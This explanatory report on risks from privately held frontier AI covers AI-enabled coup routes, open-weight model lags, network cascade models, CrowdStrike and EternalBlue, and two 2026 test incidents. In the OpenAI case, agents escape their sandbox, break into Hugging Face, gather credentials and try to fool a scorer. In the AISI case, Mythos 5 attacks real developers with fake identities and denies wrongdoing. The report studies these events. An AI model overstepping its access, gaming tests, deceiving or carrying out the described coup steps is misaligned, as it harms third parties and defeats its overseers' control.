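An employee with access to a private model could use it for fraud or blackmail, or bias what it tells other people. Stix and colleagues mention that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation". Outsiders had some chance of noticing this because Grok 3 was a public product, but they would have had almost no chance with an internal model.

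In Apollo's second main scenario, one company gains far more power. Its AI research speeds up through better software alone, which outsiders could easily miss. The company fills most of its jobs with copies of its best system, which work day and night and much faster than people. It could then outcompete human-run firms in almost any industry it entered. Regulators would struggle to keep up, and a strike would have little effect on a company with few human workers.

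An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of the newest system might begin with harmless projects and drift into using it for their own ends. The system could write propaganda, work out how to pressure particular people and plan complicated schemes. The executive would not need human assistants, who in ordinary corporate abuse may object or leave a paper trail.

The Apollo team adds that a company could gain political power without planning to. If a government came to depend on one company's AI for intelligence analysis and military strategy, the company would have influence over the government's decisions in those areas.

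#### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

An ordinary coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officers to pass on orders, and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do enough of this work for a very small group, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy. Davidson discussed the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

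The paper describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others then buy, such as military robots that pass every inspection and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than any human at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

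The last of these depends most on private development. To succeed, the plotters would have to complete several steps and would meet some resistance at each.

They would need a system well ahead of everyone else's. Rival companies are the main obstacle, and a substantial one at the current pace. By the formula given earlier, when capability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's system is about 1.8 times as capable as that of a rival three months behind. If both companies progressed twice as fast, it would be 3.2 times as capable. If only the leader sped up, the gap would keep growing. Rivals also help only if they are willing to work with the government and the government can use their systems in time.

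The system would have to carry out illegal orders. Companies train their public models to refuse such requests, but helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse, already exist for testing. Giving the system a secret loyalty would take more work. The 2024 experiments with hidden triggers suggest that this is possible, at least in a simple form. Someone who inspected the training data might find the loyalty, and it might not survive later training by other people.

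The plotters would also have to hide the plan from their colleagues. Many employees at today's companies talk, including those who spoke to Axios in November, but this protection weakens as AI takes over the work. Restricting access to a model to prevent theft can also make abuse by insiders easier, because fewer people are there to witness it.

Turning all this into control of a country is probably the hardest part. The state has the army, the police and the courts, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity. Stix and colleagues list ways around these obstacles, including hacking automated military systems, developing weapons in secret and paralysing the government's response before anyone can organise resistance. Hacking works much better against weapons that run on software and need few human operators, so the danger depends on how far the armed forces have automated, which outsiders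 can partly observe. The state's powers offer much less protection against a coup led by a president or a general, who already commands some of those forces.

Even a successful coup might not leave the plotters in charge. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that people who use AI to seize power must trust it completely, because they can't easily use other humans to keep it in check. If the system had goals of its own, it could take power from them.

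#### How this differs from market dominance

The coup argument concerns a company, or a few people in it, whom the government can no longer compel to obey. This is different from economic dominance. Large technology companies already have great economic power, and a company with the best AI could become much richer than any of them, which would lead to high prices, lobbying and weak competition. But a dominant firm still pays taxes, and a court can still fine it or break it up.

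Dependence on a single supplier lies between the two. A government that couldn't run its defence ministry for a week without one company's AI might hesitate to enforce the law against that company, even if nobody at the company had planned a coup. The dependence would build up over years and leave contracts and budgets that journalists and legislators can examine.

A secret plan would give much less notice. Colleagues are best placed to spot one. They might notice that a small team has unusual access, or that someone has switched off the records of what the team does with the system. If one of them spoke up early, the government could have months to act, but if nobody did, it might not learn of the plan until the coup began.

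### Rivals and open-weight developers

Other companies can develop the same capability through their own research, however well the first company protects its work. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had observed. Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival in this field was therefore probably only weeks. Open-weight developers take longer to catch up, but their models matter more for warning time because anyone can use them without supervision.

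Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best proprietary models range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general capability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Also in May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. Most recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December.

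| Date | Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
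| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, which developers can't easily train for. GLM-5.3's ranking also depends on the test. Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws on one benchmark, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it well behind on Epoch AI's broader index of hacking skill.

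CAISI's method also shows what a lag means in practice. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good (3^(460/200)). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A lag of some months can therefore leave a large difference in capability.

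The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 found that it was worse at hacking than the most capable models. Those models gained the ability to run any code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, on average. Kimi K3 never did, although it beat GLM-5.2 overall.

Attackers may still prefer the weaker model because it is cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 a task for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

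Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that the lag might grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and to distillation. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, works only if a rival can get those outputs, so it gives a company a safety reason to keep its model private.

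Keeping a capability private can also reduce the warning that the lag gives defenders. All these estimates count from the release of the leading model, and AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a company has a dangerous capability on 1 January and an open-weight developer will match it on 1 September through its own research. Defenders have seven months to prepare if the company announces the capability on 1 February, but only one if it waits until 1 August. The estimates also describe past lags, and AISI cautions that it can't predict when open-weight models will match the jumps of April 2026.

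### Whether capability quickly becomes impact

Everything so far assumes that a capability matters soon after it gets out. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. It distinguishes between the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. In slides on the argument, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as one of a product, and stresses the big gap between the two.

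A product's adoption is often the slowest step. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to test it, train its staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades in fields where errors are dangerous. They also think exam and benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects.

Rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute this, because the argument is mostly about how institutions absorb new technology. Hospitals, for example, don't change their procedures faster because a model has proved a theorem. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) likewise objected to readers who had come round to its view because GPT-5 disappointed them.

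The argument is strong against some of the routes above. A coup that relies on automated weapons can't happen until armies have bought them, and a company can't take over whole industries while customers and regulators are still deciding whether to trust its products. The argument is weaker against loss of control, which requires adoption only inside an AI company, where adoption has been very fast.

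A private capability can harm people who have never used an AI system, through attacks on software they already use. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the corrected browser reached users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and an attack would have needed only one click from a user.

Attackers also face delays, because they have to choose targets, avoid the police and find a way to make money. A criminal gang may be no better than a hospital at reorganising its work around AI. But a single capable group can do a great deal of damage, while a defence works only where people install it, and a hospital that takes years to approve an AI tool may also take months to update the software on its scanners. Slow adoption therefore tends to lengthen response time more than warning time.

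## How does one failure become a cascade across society?

When a dangerous capability gets out of a company, whether the damage spreads beyond the first few victims depends mostly on how they are connected to everyone else. Engineers, physicists and sociologists were studying such connections long before AI became a concern. Many systems can fail together because they share a part that breaks. Failure can also pass from one organisation to others connected to it. And two networks, such as electricity and telecommunications, can depend on each other so heavily that a failure in one causes failures in the other, which in turn damage the first, until both collapse.

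### Sharing a part that breaks

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it never happens. Now suppose all ten depend on a single supplier that fails on 1% of days, and they fail only when it does. All ten firms then fail together on 1% of days, or three to four times a year.

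If ten firms switch to a shared supplier, an inspector who checks them one at a time will see no change, because each firm still fails on 1% of days. Days with any failure become rarer. At least one firm fails on 9.6% of days when the causes are separate (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but on only 1% when the supplier is the shared cause. A big supplier can also hire better engineers than its customers can. If it fails on only 0.1% of days, each customer fails a tenth as often as before, but all ten fail on the same day 10¹⁷ times as often as when their failures were independent. Each firm can therefore have good reasons to choose the same supplier as its rivals, even though these choices together increase the danger of a common-mode failure.

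Something like this happened on 19 July 2024 to Windows computers running Falcon, a program from the American security company CrowdStrike that watches for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a small configuration file to help Falcon spot new attack techniques, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

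CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a simple mismatch. Files of this type could refer to 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. During testing, and in the first few files that customers received, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. The July file was the first to require it, and Windows crashed when Falcon read past the end of its list. The tool that checked files before release had assumed Falcon would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the July file.

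Customers who chose to run an older version of the Falcon software as a precaution still had little protection, because that setting did not cover configuration files, which CrowdStrike sent out without a staged rollout. A trial on a small group of machines would probably have exposed the fault.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effect was much more severe than if the file had hit a random 1% of the world's computers, because CrowdStrike's customers include many of the organisations that run critical services. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes a study that found disruption at at least 759 American hospitals. The researchers identified 1,098 disrupted hospital services,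 239 of which dealt directly with patients.

Finance was less badly affected. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported "minimal consumer harm" in *CrowdStrike outage*. It also found that some affected firms provided services to other financial firms, which widened the disruption. The common-mode failure had therefore started a small cascade, which died out.

Nobody outside CrowdStrike had any warning. Withdrawing the file didn't fix machines that had already crashed, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

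The outage was also an easy case in some ways, because the company knew exactly what it had sent, wanted to undo it and told everyone how. An attacker with the same access could have picked the worst moment, destroyed data and struck again during the repairs. So the outage is better evidence of how far one supplier's failure can spread than of how much harm it can do.

AI may weaken the protection that firms get from using different suppliers. If ten firms run ten different programs, a team of human attackers that needs 30 days to break into each one would need 300 days for all ten, and the first victim could warn the rest. If an AI model needs only one day per program, attackers who can run ten copies of it could break into all ten firms in one day. The firms would then fail together even though they share no software.

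### Passing failure to the neighbours

Trouble can also reach organisations that never used the faulty part, which common-mode failure doesn't explain. The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled this kind of spread in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). He wanted to know why systems that withstand thousands of small shocks occasionally collapse after one that looks no different from the others.

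The model consists of nodes, which could be firms, and links between them. A node fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 0.18, a firm with five trading partners fails as soon as one of them does, because 1/5 is 0.20, but a firm with six survives the loss of one, because 1/6 is about 0.17. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour can bring it down, which at this threshold means any firm with five or fewer partners.

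Suppose now that one firm fails in a very large network. To find out whether the failure keeps spreading, follow one link from that firm to a neighbour. Let pₖ be the share of all firms that have k links, and let z be the mean number of links. A firm with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a firm with one, so the chance that this neighbour has k links is k·pₖ/z, and not simply pₖ. If the neighbour has at most five links, it fails too, and can pass the failure along its other k − 1 links. If it has six or more, the failure stops there. Each link that carries failure therefore leads, on average, to this many new ones:

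R = Σ (k − 1) · k·pₖ / z, for k from 1 to 5

R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If R is above 1, the failure can spread to a large part of the network, and if it is below 1, the failure dies out.

The simplest random network is one in which every pair of firms has the same small chance of being linked. The number of links per firm then follows a Poisson distribution, pₖ = e^(−z) zᵏ / k!. Multiplying by k(k − 1) cancels the two largest factors of k! and leaves

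k(k − 1)·pₖ = z² · e^(−z) z^(k−2) / (k − 2)!

Apart from the z², the right-hand side is the Poisson probability of the number k − 2. As k goes from 2 to 5, k − 2 goes from 0 to 3 (the term for k = 1 is zero). The sum is therefore z² × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3), and dividing by z gives the condition for a large cascade:

z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) > 1

| Mean number of links (z) | P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) | R | Can one failure start a large cascade? |
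|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 0.857 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.433 | 1.73 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.265 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.151 | 0.91 | No |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.34 | No |

The table shows that links have two opposite effects. When firms have very few links, the network consists of small, separate clusters, so a failure cannot spread far. Adding links joins the clusters and lets a failure spread further, but it also makes each firm less dependent on any one partner. Above a mean of about 5.8 links per firm, enough firms can absorb the loss of one partner that a single failure nearly always stops spreading.

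"No" at z = 6 needs qualification, because the condition is exact only for an infinitely large network and a very small shock. Watts simulated a network of 1,000 nodes with a mean of 6.14 links per node, which is slightly past the limit. In 1,000 trials, nearly all the failures died out quickly, but one took down almost the whole system. Dense networks behave like this near the limit because the links that usually absorb a shock also spread it through the whole network once enough neighbours have failed. A long record of small failures is therefore weak evidence that a large one can't happen.

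The result also changes when many firms fail at once. A firm with six partners survives the loss of one but not of two, since 1/6 is below the 0.18 threshold and 2/6 is above it. If a common-mode failure knocks out a random 5% of firms, the chance that such a firm loses at least two partners is about 3%. If it knocks out 20%, the chance is 34%, and the firms that fail as a result then endanger others. So a network that could absorb any single failure may still collapse after an attack on software that a fifth of its members use.

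Attackers are more likely to set off a large cascade if they start with a well-connected node. In Watts's model, if the largest connected cluster of vulnerable nodes makes up a share S of the network, a failed node with k links touches that cluster with probability 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ. When S is 1%, a node with 4 links has about a 4% chance of setting off a large cascade, while one with 100 links has a 63% chance. This advantage nearly disappears in networks where all nodes have about the same number of links, but cloud providers and payment systems have far more links than their customers.

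### When two networks need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how this mutual dependence affects a system's resilience. The model pairs each node in one network with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network, called the giant component.

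Suppose a storm destroys some power stations. The computers that depend on them lose power, which cuts other computers off from the main communications network. The power stations that relied on those computers then shut down, isolating still more power stations. The process repeats until the losses stop or nothing is left.

A single random network is hard to destroy in this way. It keeps a connected core as long as the surviving share of nodes is above 1/z, where z is again the mean number of links per node. With a mean of four links per node, the core survives until 75% of the nodes are gone. Two coupled networks of the same kind need a surviving share above 2.4554/z. With four links, that threshold is 0.614, so both networks collapse after a loss of about 39% of the nodes.

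| Mean number of links | Loss that breaks up a single network | Loss that breaks up two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 2% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 8 | 88% | 69% |

Coupling weakens sparse networks most. With an average of 2.5 links per node, a single network can lose more than half its nodes before it fragments, but a coupled pair fragments after losing one in fifty.

In this model, more links within a network always help, because each link provides an alternative route, like a second power line into a town. Damage spreads through the dependence between the two networks. In Watts's model, more links don't always help, because a link exposes a firm to its neighbour's failure.

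The coupled networks also collapse suddenly. In a single network, the core shrinks smoothly as nodes disappear, and after a loss of 39% it still contains about 54% of the original nodes. In the coupled pair, the core still contains about 31% of the nodes just before the threshold, and a slightly larger loss destroys it completely. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes close to the threshold, the core dropped at first and then hardly changed for many rounds. In some runs it stayed there, and in others it abruptly fell to zero, so people watching such a cascade might well conclude too early that the worst was over.

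A blackout hit all of Italy on 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a 2010 study by some of the same physicists (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues), attributes the blackout to the coupling between the power grid and the communications network that controlled the grid. In a simulation on a map of the real networks, the loss of one power station disables four nearby servers, isolates three more, and eventually shuts down over half the system. The simulation illustrates how the damage could spread, but it doesn't reconstruct what happened that night.

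The same study shows that the system can lose more nodes before it collapses if only some of them depend on the other network, perhaps because the rest have backup generators. If the coupling is weak enough, the system declines gradually, as a single network does, instead of collapsing suddenly. This affects response time as well as the final damage, because a gradual decline gives engineers a chance to step in.

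A single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures hit unimportant nodes. This structure can become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. For example, a national payments centre may have excellent links to every bank and still rely on one neglected cooling system.

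### What the models leave out

None of these models can be used to estimate how likely a cascade across a real society is. Both network models assume random connections, while connections in real networks depend on geography, history and price. Their nodes either work or fail, but a hospital that loses its computers can go back to paper for a while, though more slowly and with more mistakes. People also find substitutes, such as going to another supermarket when the tills at one stop working.

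For this subject, the most important thing the network models leave out is repair. In the models, a failed node stays failed and time is not represented, so a cascade that takes an hour does the same damage as one that takes a year. In reality, people fix things while the failure spreads, and the outcome depends on which is faster. AI could speed up both the spread and the repair. The network models show where failure can spread, and comparing warning time with response time helps show whether anyone can stop it.

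Models that leave out human reactions can also be too optimistic. Frightened people withdraw money from banks unconnected to the one in trouble, and hoard fuel that isn't running short. Governments may cut off a working network because they don't know whether attackers are inside it.

Researchers also lack data. Watts noted in 2002 that nobody had good records of the size of cascades in different systems, so researchers could not tell which of his patterns real cascades follow. Even in finance, where regulators can demand answers, monitoring of critical dependencies is still at an early stage. A model with a threshold of 0.18 gives a precise answer, but no one has measured the threshold of a bank, let alone a city. The models do make a good case that a small trigger can cause a sudden and very large collapse, and that the system may look healthy until shortly before.

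### How a software flaw could become a financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied this reasoning to AI in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published in May, a month after Mythos Preview had put financial regulators on alert. In June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) set out the argument at greater length in the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. They worry less about new kinds of attack than about old kinds that AI makes faster, more frequent and much broader.

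Banks, insurers and exchanges rely on the same operating systems, cloud services, open-source programs and messaging networks. An AI model that finds a flaw in one of these gives an attacker a way into many institutions at once, and defenders usually take longer to install a fix than attackers take to exploit the flaw. Once inside a victim's network, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, 65% less than a year earlier, according to CrowdStrike figures cited by Adrian and colleagues.

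If several institutions fail at once, the payments they owe others stop arriving. Suppose a bank starts the day with £10 million in cash, expects to receive £100 million from other banks and has to pay out £100 million. If 8% of the incoming payments fail, it can still pay everyone. If 15% fail, it is £5 million short, and some of its own payments fail in turn. In Watts's model, the bank is a node with a threshold slightly above 10%. It can withstand the loss of one of twenty equally large counterparties, which removes 5% of its incoming payments, but not one of five, which removes 20%.

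A bank in this position has a liquidity problem, meaning that it owns more than it owes but can't get enough cash today. It may try to borrow, but other banks will hesitate to lend to one whose systems might be compromised. It may then sell bonds or shares in a hurry. If many banks do this at once, prices fall, and everyone who holds the same assets looks weaker and may have to sell as well. Economists call this a fire sale, and it can hurt institutions that the attackers never touched.

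Loss of confidence needs even less of a connection to spread. Customers who hear that an attack has hit "the banks" can't easily tell which ones are safe, so it may be sensible for each customer to withdraw their money, even though it would be disastrous if they all did.

Payment systems have little time to recover from a failure. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Bank of England staff, describes the Bank's expectation that the financial system should complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even under severe stress. That leaves hours to recover, whereas the last Falcon installations took days to come back after the CrowdStrike outage. Firms can narrow this gap by restoring their most important services first, and the FCA found that firms which had mapped those services before the outage were able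 to do so.

There is good evidence for the early links of this chain. Adeney and colleagues list a July 2024 outage at Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, and 2023 cyberattacks on ION, which provides software for derivatives trading, and on the American arm of a large Chinese bank. Adrian and colleagues add a February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services. None of these turned into a general financial crisis. The later links, from missed payments to fire sales and bank runs, have occurred in crises with other causes, but no cyberattack has yet produced all of them. Central banks can also interrupt the chain by lending cash to solvent banks that run short.

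In May the IMF warned that two buffers limiting the risk would probably erode quickly. One was that few people had access to AI with advanced hacking skills. That buffer has already weakened considerably, because anyone can now download capable open-weight models such as GLM-5.3.

The other buffer is specialised financial software, which is harder to attack than open-source programs because outsiders can't read its source code. But Adrian and colleagues report that advanced AI can find flaws even in old or specialised programs written in languages that few human attackers know. Such software also tends to come from small suppliers that take longer to issue fixes, particularly in poorer countries. A bank with unusual software is less likely to be breached in the first wave of attacks, but may stay vulnerable for longer once attackers target it.

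A financial cascade could also start without an attack. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) points out that many AI trading systems may react to the same news in the same way and cause a sudden crash, even if each one works as intended. Adrian also warns regulators against steering firms towards a short list of approved AI providers, because one provider's failure could then hit more firms.

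The damage could spread beyond finance. The IMF observes that banks share much of their digital infrastructure with energy, telecommunications and public services. A single flaw could therefore disrupt a bank, its electricity supplier and its phone lines on the same day, and the bank's recovery plan may well assume that the electricity and phones still work.

### EternalBlue, a secret capability that got out

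The closest precedent for a private capability that escaped and spread is EternalBlue, an attack tool that did not involve AI. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it to exploit a flaw it had found in how Windows computers share files. The tool let an intruder take control of a vulnerable machine over a network without any action by the user. The NSA kept the flaw secret, reportedly for more than five years, because telling Microsoft would have meant losing the tool.

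After the NSA learned that someone had obtained its EternalBlue exploit, it reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online, after which anyone with modest skills could use it.

On 12 May, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England, and some hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere. A security researcher noticed that the worm checked for a particular web address before running. He registered the address, and most copies stopped spreading, which limited the damage. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

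Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days. Most victims ran Windows 7, which the fix covered, but they had not installed it. Some had older systems that Microsoft no longer supported. Others ran medical or industrial equipment they couldn't easily take offline, or had no one whose job it was to install updates.

Even when people are steadily installing the fix, 59 days can be too few. Suppose the share of machines without the fix halves every 30 days, and each infected machine reaches 20 others before someone disconnects it. The worm keeps growing while more than one in 20 machines, or 5%, lack the fix. After 59 days, 26% still lack it, so each infection causes about five more. The share falls to 5% only after 130 days. The response time is therefore 130 days and the warning time is 59, which leaves 71 days of exposure.

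NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after Microsoft released the fix and more than six weeks after WannaCry made front pages around the world. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to a tax program that many companies in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no realistic way to get their files back. Once inside a company, it spread with EternalBlue and also used passwords collected from infected machines to log in to others. A computer with the fix could still be infected if NotPetya found a working password for it on another machine on the same network.

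NotPetya combined several of the mechanisms described above. The tax program was a shared supplier, and the attack spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies through their internal networks. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, and lorries queued outside port terminals that could no longer process containers. The drug maker Merck lost production. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

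The comparison with private AI has limits. EternalBlue exploited one flaw, which one fix could close, but a stolen or leaked AI model could keep finding new flaws after defenders had repaired the old ones. Defenders would also probably have less than 59 days now that AI can turn published fixes into attacks so quickly. But they now have AI to help them find and repair flaws, which they lacked in 2017, and an AI company that shares its model with software makers early can give them more notice than the NSA gave Microsoft.

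The NotPetya malware forced Maersk to reinstall thousands of servers and tens of thousands of PCs. The company's staff found only one surviving copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. That copy was in Ghana, on a machine that a local power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it.

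## What happened when AI systems under test acted on outside systems?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during two tests of their hacking skills, the first run by OpenAI and the second by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody had decided to release anything in either case, so both are relevant to the claim that a capability kept private can still affect society.

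### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant each to work alone.

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release took most of the actions that followed. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month, played a smaller part.

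According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the attack began on 8 July, when agents found a way onto the internet. The next day they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found working login credentials for Hugging Face that users had exposed online. On 11 July they broke into the live systems that serve Hugging Face's customers, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access to several clusters of machines. The attack ended on 13 July.

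Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected it earlier that week with the help of AI that sifts through security data. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, this system had connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face could see that the attacker was an AI system, but didn't know which model it was or who was running it. It informed law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

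OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because agents were by then attacking the company's own research computers. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. The agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym but advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed, security staff discovered that agents had also taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests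 on 7 July, a day before the agents got back online. The people who led the response to the 5 July incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another.

The known damage is modest. According to Hugging Face's findings, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected a large number of internal credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software it offers to the public. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services.

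Cleaning up took much more work than the list of stolen data suggests. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to the security training organisation SANS. The agents had also left some of their attack tools and stolen files in public storage. A security firm describes in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* how it retrieved 510 items from there, and a criminal watching could have done the same.

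### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, though it kept the right to redact their findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on behalf of METR and Redwood Research that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents on the board whose activity the researchers could follow once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly took part. These counts are approximate because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

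OpenAI first said the models were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were stuck on tasks that had no solution. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 (22%) made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating but expected the scorer to reject it. They had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so the attack could not have improved their results.

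The agents showed no sign of a long-term plan, which counts against the more dramatic versions of the argument that AI systems tend to seek power. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that drifted from their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. The narrow goal of passing a test was enough to produce some of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Some agents recognised that they were attacking an unrelated company and carried on after another agent told them to go ahead, while others refused to take part.

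### The British test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which AISI asked agents running on seven models to break into simulated company networks. The institute left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35.

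In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. It had mistaken two outside developers for part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused the code. When another user publicly called it malicious, Mythos 5 denied any wrongdoing. This happened between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within an hour.

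The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes an experiment on whether the model knew that its targets were real, the results of which AISI published in October. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. In some versions, they added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often with this information. When asked separately, it often agreed that an attack would be harmful.

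A model in a replay has good reason to doubt what it is told, since the replay really is a test. But if Mythos 5 had simply been confused, it should have made mistakes in both directions, and it never wrongly concluded that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whichever conclusion let it continue.

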